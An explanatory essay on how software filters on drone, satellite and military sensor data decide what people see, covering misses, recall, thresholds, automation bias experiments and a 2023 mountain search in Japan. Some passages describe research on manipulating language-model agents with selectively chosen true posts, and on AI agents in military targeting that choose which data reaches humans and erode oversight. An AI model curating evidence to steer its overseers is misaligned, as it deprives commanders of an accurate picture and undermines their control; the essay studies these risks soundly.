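# How AI filters on sensor data shape what human decision makers see

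## What a filtered sensor feed is, and why its misses are hard to see

A filter on sensor data is any software step that determines which data a person looks at. Some filters delete recordings or select what is sent over a radio link. Others draw boxes on an image or rank detections. Search-and-rescue teams use them on drone video, satellite operators on images of the ground, and armed forces on video, radar and intercepted communications. In each case the sensors collect more than the available people can examine, so the person in charge acts on the part that gets through the filter.

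A filter that marks a boulder as a missing hiker has produced a false alarm (or false positive), which anyone who looks at the picture can correct. If the filter marks nothing in a picture that does show the hiker, it has produced a miss (or false negative), and nobody corrects it because nothing prompts anyone to open that picture.

### From the sensor to the decision

Suppose one small drone is searching for a missing hiker. First, its camera has to point at her. The pilot or a route-planning program chooses where the drone flies and how high. Height matters because a person seen from 100 metres or more covers only a few pixels, according to *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026), a study of detectors for search drones.

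Next the software reads the video, but not necessarily every frame. The drone system in Venkat and Anjali's *What a gated sensing pipeline never looks at* (2026) reads 15 frames a second from video shot at about 30, and runs its object detector on a third of the frames it reads.

The drone's radio can carry only a fraction of one video stream, so the onboard computer might send small cut-out pictures of the most promising spots. *Semantics First, Pixels Later* (Xu, 2026) has the drone send short event records, averaging 25 bytes, before any picture. Such a record contains little more than the fact that several people converged at a particular place and time.

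The detector gives each candidate a confidence score, and the software reports those above a cut-off. The scores therefore determine what the drone sends and what the pilot's screen highlights. The resulting box or alert, called a cue, directs the pilot's attention to one part of the image. Software may also rank the candidates and shorten the list, which can remove correct detections. In a set of mountain search photographs, Venkat and Anjali found that a standard detector had the person among its detections in 81% of cases, but among its top 16 in only 71%.

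Finally, a person or program summarizes the flags. In Xu's system, a language model answers the operator's questions from a table of event records. In a military chain, an analyst writes a report for a commander, and the meaning of a flag can change along the way. Hart (2020), in *Vulnerabilities and Challenges of Integrating AI into Future Air Force Intelligence Systems*, gives the example of a sensor that highlights unusual objects. An analyst reports one as an anomaly, and a commander orders an airstrike on it. Hart argues that if this happens often enough, people come to treat the anomaly detector as a threat detector, even though the sensor hasn't changed.

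Evidence can drop out at four stages along this route:

- Never collected. A shop's camera points at the till while the thief comes in at the back. In the hiker's case, the drone flies up the wrong valley.
- Collected but not kept. A dashboard camera records over last week's journeys. The drone's software skips the one frame in which the hiker is visible, or deletes the video after sending its findings.
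- Kept but not shown. A job offer sits in a spam folder. The hiker is on the drone's memory card, but her score fell below the cut-off.
- Shown but not used. A driver sees the fuel warning light and drives on. The box around the hiker appears while the pilot is busy avoiding a power line.

Somebody can go back and check the video as long as the memory card exists. If the system deletes the video, the hiker's image is lost, along with the best way to find out how much the filter missed.

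### The case for filtering

People have good reasons to build and buy these filters. At a trade fair in September 2026, Ismar Avdic of the drone company Stratus Autonomous said that "no one has time to analyze 6,000 pictures". McNabb's report on the session, *When Drones Generate 6,000 Images, Who Looks at Them?* (2026), also quotes an inspection software supplier who expects more frequent flights to produce 10 or 20 times more data.

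Often the full data could not reach an analyst even without a filter. *GLIDE* (2025) describes a design for drones and a ground vehicle that search together. Each drone detects victims on board and transmits only compact messages, because streaming raw images over its link is impractical. *Wireless Network Demands of Data Products from Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2023) reports that after Hurricane Ian struck Florida, the wireless network had too little capacity for the data the drones produced, and data managers made nightly trips to the county's emergency operations centre. A search leader in that position can use filtered data immediately or wait until the next day for the full data.

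Showing people everything can also have lethal consequences. In February 2010 an American helicopter fired on three trucks in Afghanistan and killed 23 civilians. The drone operators had not reported civilians in the trucks, although there was evidence of children. Army officials blamed information overload, according to press reports cited by Zak, Parmet and Oron-Gilad (2020) in *GiCoMAF*. In the terms above, this evidence was shown but not used. In response, Zak and colleagues built a filter that uses ratings from thirteen professional drone operators to learn which symbols on a crowded military map matter to the mission.

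Douglas Matty, then director of the US Army's AI Task Force, gave the designers' argument for filtering in *Project Convergence*, a Breaking Defense article written before the army's 2021 exercises. He said the software sent only what a person needed for the next action, so it did not have to "flood the individual user with a bunch of false detections", and that the mission went faster with a human involved than many had feared. He also pointed out that filtering is not new. A missile-defence radar may already drop low, slow contacts because its designers built it to look for ballistic missiles.

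Filtering does save time and reduce false alarms, and most large sensor systems have no realistic alternative to it. But users notice these benefits and do not notice what the software held back. Zak and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own design, since automatic filtering can lower operators' awareness, especially of the items it does not show. Misses also matter more as armed forces consolidate their tools. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven, the US military's AI-enabled data system, has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems, Croxton reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Where those systems examined the same data separately, one might have caught what another missed.

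### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a filter scans 10,000 photographs from a search, and 50 of them show people. These figures are invented, but the proportions are not unusual.

| | Person in the photograph | No person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flags it | 40 | 160 (false alarms) | 200 |
| Filter does not flag it | 10 (misses) | 9,790 | 9,800 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The base rate is how common targets are before any filtering, here 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. Recall is the share of real targets that the filter flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real targets, here 40 of 200, or 20%. The discard pile is the 9,800 photographs that the filter examined but did not pass on.

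Some familiar measures, such as accuracy, are useless when the base rate is low. This filter classifies 98.3% of the photographs correctly, but a filter that flagged nothing would classify 99.5% correctly.

The searchers receive only the top row, so they can work out precision by counting the people in the 200 photographs, but they cannot work out recall, which depends on the 10 misses in the second row. If there had been 60 misses, recall would have been 40%, but the searchers would have received the same 200 photographs. Estimating recall requires another procedure, such as planting known targets in the data (seeded targets) and counting how many come through.

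Searchers could check what the filter discarded, but this takes time. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of searching for information oneself, also makes them less likely to do it. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong cue, and omission errors, in which a person fails to notice or act on something because the aid did not point it out, as can happen when a filter misses something.

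### What the threshold does

Someone has to choose a detector's threshold, the score above which it reports something. Venkat and Anjali tested a small standard detector, YOLO11n, on photographs from 15 mountain locations that were not in its training data. At a strict threshold, it found 45.1% of the people and made 0.87 false detections per frame. At a looser threshold, it found 53.1% and made 1.68 false detections per frame.

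If a pilot switched from the looser setting to the stricter one, false marks would fall from about 200 a minute to about 100 at two frames a second, although one boulder can account for many of them. The pilot would see that improvement at once. The detector would also miss eight more people in every hundred, but nothing on the screen would show this. A team that adjusts its threshold by what it can see will therefore tend to set it too high.

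The pressure to raise the threshold is strongest at a new site. Venkat and Anjali had set the strict threshold at other locations, where it gave no more than 0.5 false detections per frame. At the new ones it gave 0.87, and 1.70 in an earlier run of the same recipe. A pilot who sees three times the expected number of false marks in an unfamiliar valley has good reason to raise the threshold on the spot, but cannot know how that affects recall there.

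Some designs recheck uncertain detections before discarding them. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a simulated search with several drones and one operator, who sets two confidence thresholds. When a detection clears only the lower threshold, the drone scans the spot again and sends the operator an alert that expires. If the second scan doesn't raise confidence and the operator has been too busy to look, the drone dismisses the detection. This process catches some faint targets that would otherwise be missed, but whether it catches others depends on how busy the operator is at the time.

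A better filter can partly avoid the trade-off between misses and false detections. When Venkat and Anjali had a larger model on the ground re-score the drone's 16 best candidates, recall rose from 44.9% to 53.7%. False detections also fell, from 0.86 to 0.64 per frame, though the drop was uneven across locations and could have been due to chance. But someone still has to choose a threshold for any filter, and the pilot can still see false detections more easily than misses.

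### What an empty screen means

Suppose the search leader thinks there is a 30% chance that the hiker is in a certain area. The drone covers the area and the filter flags nothing. How likely is it now that the hiker is there?

Assume the filter has 80% recall and never raises a false alarm. The screen can be empty because she is there and the filter missed her, with probability 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, or because she is not there, with probability 0.70. The chance that she is there, given an empty screen, is therefore 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.70), or about 8%. In general, for a prior chance *p* and recall *r*, this chance is *p*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)]. The leader can reasonably send the team elsewhere.

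If recall falls to zero, for example because of fog on the lens, the same formula gives 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70), which is 30%. The leader has learned nothing from the flight, and the screen looks the same as it did before.

Recall can be close to zero even when the equipment works properly. Venkat and Anjali filmed a volunteer who kept still, in ordinary clothes, from heights of 60 to 117 metres. The best version of the standard detector included the volunteer among its top 16 candidates in 0 to 7.5% of samples. When the same person wore a bright vest, it did so in up to 100% of samples at 90 metres. These were small tests at one site, and they cannot separate the effects of clothing, pose, height and tree cover. But if 7.5% is the right recall for a hiker lying injured in a brown jacket, an empty screen lowers the 30% only to about 28%. Flying over her for longer helps less than one might hope,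 because the brown jacket also makes her hard to detect in later frames.

The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people aboard, went wrong in this way without any AI. Two ships listened for 31 days for the acoustic beacons on the flight recorders and heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they later used that result to build a probability map for the French investigators. They represented the wreck's possible positions as 75,000 points. As in the hiker example, they multiplied the weight of each point by the chance that the search would have failed if the wreck lay there, then rescaled the results to add up to one.

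Stone and colleagues put the chance of detecting a beacon within range at 0.77, which already allowed for the possibility that the crash had destroyed the beacons. Every point the ships had covered, including the wreck's location, therefore kept only 23% of its weight before rescaling. Searchers reached the wreck in April 2011, and when investigators connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, it gave no signal. Stone and colleagues had been uneasy enough to draw a second map that assumed both beacons had failed, and the wreck lay in a high-probability area on that map.

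In *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, Stone (2014) preferred, with hindsight, a single calculation that covers both the position of the wreck and the state of the beacons. The leader can do the same for the hiker. If the leader thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the detector is not working at all, and otherwise trusts the 80% figure, an empty screen leaves a 13% chance that she is in the area, compared with 8% if the leader trusted the detector fully. The empty screen also raises the chance that the detector is not working from 20% to about 25%.

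Designers have tried to make silence more informative. The drone system in Venkat and Anjali's earlier case study sends a regular "heartbeat" message so that the ground can tell a quiet scene from a dead radio. The heartbeat does not show whether a running system is able to report events. On two of the four flights for which the researchers had staged events, the software never gathered enough observations to judge what was unusual, so it could not report anything, but the heartbeats still arrived. Over the four flights, it found one staged event in seven. Xu adds a "withheld" record, which the drone sends when it lacks the data to decide whether an event took place. This is an improvement, but it can cover only the failures that the software can recognise. When Xu's software ran at the frame rate that a small onboard computer could sustain, its recall for events fell from 0.69 to 0.28.

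### True reports, false picture

A filter can also mislead when it delivers many reports and all of them are true. If a flood strands 50 people on open ground and 50 under trees, a detector that finds 90% of the first group and 10% of the second will put 45 people in the open and 5 under trees on the emergency manager's map. Checking each report would reveal no error, but a manager who divided the boats according to the map would send 90% of them to open ground, even though half the people are under trees.

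A manager can catch a wrong report by checking it again. But a set of reports can be unrepresentative even when every report in it is correct, because the filter misses a larger share of what is there in some places than in others. To notice this, the manager needs to know how the filter's recall differs between open ground and trees, which rechecking the reports won't show.

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, show that a selection of true statements can mislead a reader. They used a language model to choose true fragments from Twitter posts about six news events and arrange them to suggest a rumour that no single fragment established. They then asked 14 language models whether the posts supported the rumour, and 12 of them accepted it more than 65% of the time. In the posts about a siege at a Sydney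 café, for example, a count of 13 people appeared next to reports about hostages, and a model concluded that there were 13 hostages. The readers were language models and the selection was hostile, so the percentages do not apply to a commander using an ordinary filter, but such a filter can also mislead without passing on anything false.

Language-model agents may now also do the selecting. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) examines their use in the "kill chain", the military term for the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Such an agent can direct sensors, choose which data to trust or discard, and decide when to ask a human. Davidovic concedes that it is unclear how far such uses have progressed in practice, but cites the US Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026, which calls for agents in battle management. In a summary of the paper, Davidovic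 compares the agent to a police officer who gives a prosecutor true evidence of guilt but leaves out the video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor brings the charge in good faith, but the officer has determined the outcome.

The comparison fits any filter, even one with a fixed threshold. But the agent's selection rule can change during the mission as it draws on its memory of earlier observations. A team that tests a fixed filter before a flight knows the same rule will apply during it, whereas an agent's rule may have changed since it was tested. Davidovic concludes that no amount of judgement by developers or commanders beforehand can make up for this, and that militaries cannot justifiably use such agents to combine data for lethal decisions. That is a strong conclusion when the use of these systems is still so poorly documented, and it would weaken if testers found ways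 to bound how far an agent's selection can drift.

This drift has been observed in practice, in software that doesn't use a language model. The software in Venkat and Anjali's case study learned during each flight which places usually had vehicles, and reported only vehicles in unusual places. On one flight, the researchers had parked a black pickup across a driveway as an event for the system to find. The truck stayed there for the whole flight, continually adding to the software's count of vehicles at that spot. Its unusualness score was 0.129, below the threshold of 0.55, so the system never reported it.

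## Experiments on how people use evidence that has been chosen for them

Suppose a pilot is looking for a missing hiker, and a detector draws a box around a boulder while the hiker lies unmarked elsewhere in the picture. The pilot may overlook her because the box draws attention to the boulder, because the pilot searches the rest of the picture less thoroughly than someone without a detector would, or because the pilot takes the lack of a second box as a sign that there is nobody else to find. An observer would see the same result in each case, but the causes need different remedies. Making the box fainter, for instance, would not help a pilot who assumes that unmarked areas are empty.

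Economists have studied how people interpret silence, using games in which one player chooses what another sees. Psychologists have studied attention and search, using simulated cockpits, X-ray images of luggage and augmented-reality headsets.

### Why full scepticism leaves nothing hidden

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a "persuasion game". A salesman knows several facts about a product and may report or conceal each one, but he cannot misreport any, because the buyer can check or the law forbids it. His commission rises with the quantity he sells, so he wants the buyer to think highly of the product. Milgrom proved that if the buyer takes the salesman's motives into account, the salesman will disclose everything relevant to her decision. Milgrom credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

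Suppose the quality of the product is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The salesman holds a certificate that states the number, and he can show it or say nothing. The buyer pays whatever she expects the quality to be. If all salesmen said nothing, she would expect the average, 3, and a salesman with a 4 or a 5 would earn more by showing his certificate. Once those salesmen show theirs, silence is worth less, which gives others a reason to speak:

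| Numbers that silence could be hiding | Average, which the buyer pays | Who gains by showing the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

In the end, the buyer assumes that a salesman who shows nothing has a 1, so she knows when a salesman has a 1 whether he shows it or hides it.

Milgrom's general proof is shorter. Let θ be the quality, x the salesman's facts and r(x) his report. He could always disclose everything, so he will choose a different report only if it leaves the buyer's estimate at least as high. This means that E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x] for every x, where E is the expected value. But a buyer who understands how salesmen behave is right on average, so both sides of the inequality have the same average. Since the left side is never smaller than the right, the two must be equal for every x. Therefore no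 report can hide anything that matters to the buyer.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer concludes that the rest are no better than the least favourable fact reported. A pilot who receives a detector's 16 highest-scoring candidates can similarly infer that everything else scored lower than the sixteenth. But a low score does not mean that nobody is there, as Venkat and Anjali's mountain photographs showed.

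### Receivers who trust silence too much

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that many people, unlike Milgrom's buyer, were not suspicious enough about information withheld from them. Participants played a simple game in which senders disclosed favourable information to receivers and withheld unfavourable information. How much the senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average.

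In the example with five numbers, suppose the buyer pays 2.5 when a salesman shows her nothing. Salesmen with a 1 or a 2 do better by staying silent, so the silent salesmen's numbers average 1.5 and she overpays by 1 on average. If she paid less than 2, the salesman with a 2 would show his certificate.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion when players did not get repeated feedback. A player who learns the hidden number after every round can work out which numbers tend to be withheld. A search leader seldom gets such feedback, because a miss is discovered only if someone later finds the hiker.

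### When the receiver does not know what the filter saw

The reasoning in the table works only if the buyer knows that every salesman has a certificate. In Milgrom's model she can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested studying a buyer who cannot tell how many facts the salesman has, but did not do so himself.

Suppose instead that half the salesmen have no certificate, do not know the quality and cannot prove their ignorance. Each of the five numbers can then come with or without a certificate, which makes ten equally likely cases. If salesmen with a 1 or a 2 hide their certificates, the buyer sees no certificate in those two cases and in the five where none exists. The average quality across these seven cases is (1 + 2 + 15) ÷ 7, or about 2.6. A salesman with a 2 therefore gains by hiding it, while one with a 3 gains by showing it. The process stops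 there, with the 1s and 2s still hidden even though the buyer has made no error.

A commander with an empty screen is in the same position as this buyer, because the filter may not have had a usable view. The "withheld" records in Xu's drone system help because they let the drone report that it had no usable view.

Unlike the salesman, a filter also has no stake in what the commander believes. The salesman discloses more when the buyer grows suspicious because her suspicion costs him money. A commander's suspicion can prompt an order for another look, but it doesn't change what the detector reports, which is whatever scores above its threshold.

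The commander also should not assume the worst about everything left unreported, as Milgrom's buyer does. In the invented search from the previous section, 9,790 of the 9,800 unflagged photographs were empty, so a leader who treated each one as likely to show a hiker would gain nothing from the filter.

Scepticism should work better on the companies that sell filters, because they do have a motive to sell. If buyers treated an unpublished recall figure as a bad one, suppliers with good figures would have a reason to publish them.

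### Events the aid did not announce

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier and others, describes an experiment in which an aid sometimes gave no alert. In a simplified flying task, eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone.

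Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to press. The experimenters told them that the aid might miss events or give faulty information, but that the map and gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events that occurred over eight runs.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. In other words, people detected 97% of the events on their own but only 59% when they had an aid that stayed silent. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% for the aided group, which does not match the average number of misses.)

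The aid was still useful overall. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They gained 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid announced correctly, but lost about two on the events it failed to announce and about four on six others, where it recommended the wrong action and they often followed it. An airline or army that counted only total errors would see the improvement, but not that people had become much worse at noticing what the aid missed.

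The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints also tended to miss more events.

Skitka then tried several remedies with 144 students. Some worked in pairs, with both partners responsible for monitoring. The experimenters told some students that they must verify the aid's instructions, and taught others about omission and commission errors. Half saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. On average the students missed 1.85 of six silent events, and none of the remedies significantly changed that number. Teaching students about the errors, however, reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six.

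The "Verify" prompt could hardly have prevented omissions, since it appeared only when the aid gave a message. The training's failure is more discouraging, because the training specifically told students to keep monitoring the instruments when the aid gave no message.

These students could check the aid by glancing at another part of the screen. A pilot whose software has withheld a picture would have to suspect that it had missed something, find the recording and watch it. If people stop checking even when a glance is enough, they are unlikely to check more when it takes much longer.

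### What a cue does to the rest of the picture

A cue saves time because it lets people skip most of the search. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, describe this with a standard model. Someone who searches n similar objects one by one will, on average, find the target about halfway through. The search therefore takes

*a* + *nT*/2,

where *T* is the time to inspect and reject one object and *a* is the time to confirm the target and respond. A perfect cue reduces this to *a* + *T*, because the person inspects only one object. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, one type of perfect cue cut the search from about 10 seconds to 5. The researchers estimated *a* at 4.6 seconds and *T* at 0.29.

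According to this model, the whole saving comes from objects that the person no longer looks at. A correct cue therefore helps by making the person search less elsewhere, and a wrong cue does harm for the same reason.

In the 2023 experiment, 56 participants searched a room containing 48 objects for a target they had just seen. Some had no help, while others wore a headset that showed an arrow pointing to the target, a small map with the target highlighted, or a picture of the target. The cues were always right for one group and wrong in 17% of trials for another. The arrow and map helped more than the picture, especially when they were right. But people followed the most effective cue more blindly when it was wrong. The picture saved less time but gave people something to compare with the object in front of them.

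There was only one target in that room, but in the hiker's case the detector marks one thing and leaves a more important one unmarked. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull studied this problem. According to a summary by Warden and colleagues, Yeh's experiments found that cues in a headset led people to detect fewer high-priority threats that had no cue. In one experiment, soldiers received cues that were right 85% of the time. Compared with a hand-held display, a headset arrow helped them more when it was right and caused more trouble when it marked the wrong thing.

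Later evidence for this effect is weaker. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) reports three experiments using a desktop display, an augmented-reality headset and a moving scene in virtual reality. People looked for a routine target that was sometimes cued and a less expected but more important target that was never cued. They clearly followed wrong cues, but there was only a trend towards missing the important target.

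Professional screeners had a similar problem with more realistic images. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 airport screeners and analysed results from 99. A simulated explosives detector drew red frames on X-ray images of bags. It marked 75% of the bombs but was not designed to find guns or knives, so the screeners had to find those themselves.

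Every group saw 32 wrong frames. In one group, all of them were on harmless bags. In another, all of them were on bags with a gun or knife outside the frame, and a third group saw half of each. Screeners missed about 8 percentage points more of the knives when some of the wrong frames were on bags that contained a weapon. The effect was smaller for guns, which are easier to spot.

The screeners recognised many of the wrong frames as wrong, so believing the cue cannot fully explain the missed knives. Perhaps they dealt with the frame, felt finished with the bag and stopped searching. Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an alarm to a second inspection, while the first screener still looks for other weapons. That way, the first screener would not have to decide whether the alarm is right.

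Missed targets by the automated aid harmed people's performance less in this experiment than in Skitka's. The screeners found 90 to 93% of the bombs even though the detector marked only 75%, so they must have found at least 60% of the unmarked ones. However, the experiment had no group without a detector, so it is unclear how many more they would have found alone.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, as Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in search experiments. Huegli and colleagues therefore have reason to expect worse results at a real checkpoint. In their experiment, 24% of the bags contained a prohibited item, whereas screeners at work see one in about 2 to 4% of bags, and the rate is that high only because airports add test items.

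A filter changes how often the people who review its output see a target. In the invented search, one in five flagged photographs showed a person, compared with about one in a thousand in the discard pile. People should therefore search the flagged photographs more accurately than the original set, and the discarded ones less accurately. Someone who rechecks the discard pile by eye may miss several of the ten people in it and so overrate the filter.

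### Checks that do not find the fault

A common answer to these problems is to ask people to check the system's output. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded how people did this. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Most of the relevant readings stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, so the researchers could see which ones each student had looked at.

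In their second experiment, 11 of 88 students accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened them all, but when the researchers stopped the simulation and questioned them, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

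Checking can also fail because people check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that a pass did not guarantee correct code.

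Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 65 of the tasks they did some checking beyond the compulsory check, but many reran an example they already had or asked the agent to look over its own code. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would reveal this defect, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not.

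In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not recognise what it meant. In the other 36 they never produced it, although they fixed two of those defects in other ways. The statement in the paper's conclusion that participants "never produced" the evidence is therefore true of only about half the tasks. Participants who missed a defect were usually confident in the result, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures.

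A search leader who checks a detector by replaying only the flagged video makes the same mistake.

Doing more research does not necessarily correct a false belief. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and let them investigate online. Participants became more confident in the answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. In a separate experiment with 192 people, half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers to a question. They were more accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall. The researchers had chosen questions on which the model was right 75% of the time, so encouraging people to doubt it could also lead them away from correct answers.

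### Telling the effects apart

Jin and colleagues' game comes closest to isolating people's failure to be suspicious enough when information is withheld. Receivers had no picture to search and no box to distract them, so they only had to decide what the missing information meant.

When the aid in Skitka's experiment stayed silent about an event, no cue for that event could have drawn the students' attention away from it. They must have monitored the gauges less, monitored them less attentively, or assumed that silence meant there was nothing to do, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Manzey and colleagues could measure searching directly because their readings were hidden, but they studied wrong diagnoses rather than missing ones. Combining hidden readings with a silent aid would be more informative than either experiment.

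Huegli and colleagues isolated the effect of where a cue appears. Their groups of screeners had the same number of alarms and the same detector performance, and reported similar levels of trust. The difference in missed knives must therefore come largely from having a wrong frame in the same image as a weapon. The experiment does not show whether the frame held the screeners' gaze or made them end the search early. Average response times were similar across groups but do not settle this, and the researchers suggest tracking eye movements.

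### What makes people more careful

Seeing the aid fail helps more than being told that it can. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 9 of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before accepted its wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen it fail near the start of the session. Even after their trust in the aid had recovered, the students who had seen the early failure checked 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others.

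The programmers also did better after Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their solutions to the first three tasks had performed. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in those tasks to 51% in the last three. They checked about as often as before but chose better tests and understood the results better. Every participant received the feedback, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

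A visible failure may also make people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the true decline could be much smaller. The decline also conflicts with the lasting effect in the spacecraft experiment, where students watched the same aid throughout one session.

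This kind of feedback is harder to arrange for a filter. The students could discover a wrong diagnosis from their instruments, and the programmers received their results from the experimenters, but a filter's users would need seeded targets to learn from its misses in the same way. Warnings and slogans are easier to provide, but Skitka's results suggest that they do little to prevent omissions.

Making people more suspicious also has drawbacks. People who experience many false alarms begin to ignore alarms, including correct ones. Suspicious people can also disregard good information, as field workers did when they ignored labels for clear roads on damage maps after Hurricanes Debby and Helene. The aim should be to make people suspicious of the filter in the places and conditions where it performs badly, which requires knowing its recall there.

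### From students to commanders

Many of these participants were students who performed unfamiliar tasks for a few hours. Training reduces some of these errors but does not remove them. Among the programmers, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. The airport screeners were trained professionals, and they too missed more knives when a frame marked a different place.

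People could also be less careful in real operations than in experiments. Huegli and colleagues argue that their screeners could not become complacent, because only 48 of the detector's 80 alarms were correct. Users have far less reason to doubt a filter that has worked well for months. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects normally develop over months or years, while experimenters have to produce them in hours.

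Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. Users who must approve one action after another stop paying close attention, and they lose skills they no longer practise. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and designing software that makes people pause at important points. Their position paper draws on other research and does not measure how quickly a particular group of overseers loses these abilities.

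A commander's job also differs from the tasks in these experiments. The students and screeners could look at the gauges or the bag themselves. A commander often receives an analyst's report on what software has flagged and may never see the original images, which makes an independent check harder. But a commander can order another flight, ask a second analyst to search without the flags, or delay a decision. Most participants had no such options.

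The percentages from these experiments therefore should not be used to estimate how often a commander will miss something. But the experiments do give good reason to doubt that an experienced person in charge will make up for a filter's misses. That person would need to know when the filter is likely to fail, and have access to what it left out and enough time to look.

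## Two mountain searches in which software picked the drone photographs to check

Rescue teams that use filters rarely publish what the software left out, but the researchers who helped with a 2023 search in Japan released the drone pictures, the software settings and the number of frames that people reviewed. Their software did not find the missing woman. In 2025, Italian rescuers used similar software to find a climber's body in under three days, and news outlets reported a breakthrough.

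### The search for Patricia Wu-Murad

Patricia Wu-Murad, a 60-year-old American, disappeared on 10 April 2023 while hiking alone on the Kumano Kodo trail in the mountains of southern Nara. Murphy and Manzini (2023) describe the search in *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue*. Police searched with helicopters for three days. The authorities considered drones but did not use them, because the dense trees made success unlikely.

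Her family then brought in private teams from the United States, whose drones filmed the area between 23 April and 15 May. The teams examined the footage by eye, which searchers call "squinting", and with a commercial program called Loc8. According to Scientific American's *Drones Are Doing the Dirty, Dangerous Work of Search and Rescue*, Loc8 looks for clusters of a chosen colour, such as the orange of a missing person's jacket. They found no sign of her with either method. On 3 May the family asked for help from the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue, to which Murphy and Manzini belong.

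The centre received 98.9 GB of imagery, made up of 128 photographs and 243 videos. In *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, Manzini and Murphy (2023) describe taking two frames from each second of video, which together with the photographs gave 18,759 images. This implies about 2 hours and 35 minutes of video. Most of the skipped frames were near copies of the ones they kept, but they could have missed a brief view of the ground through a gap in the trees.

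### How software looks for unusual colours

The centre's first method, the RX spectral classifier, does not need to know what the missing person was wearing. It looks for pixels whose colour is unusual for the picture they are in. Manzini and Murphy added rules to reduce the number of pictures that people had to review. The whole process had five steps:

1. The software shrinks each picture to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.
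2. It calculates how far each pixel's colour lies from the picture's average, using the Mahalanobis distance *D*, where *D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*). Here *x* is the pixel's colour, *μ* is the average colour, and the matrix Σ describes how the colours in the picture vary. In a forest, greens vary a lot, so a pale leaf scores low. Reds vary little, so even a dull red scores high.
3. It marks a pixel as anomalous if a distance that large would have a probability below 0.0001.
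4. It groups anomalous pixels that lie within about 14 pixels of each other.
5. It drops groups of fewer than 209 pixels, and then drops every picture that has no groups left or more than four.

The last two steps were needed because almost every picture contained some anomalous pixels. A shrunken picture has just over a million pixels, so about 100 would pass a one-in-10,000 test by chance. The rules left 5,234 pictures, or 28% of the total. People reviewed all of them and sent none to the search team.

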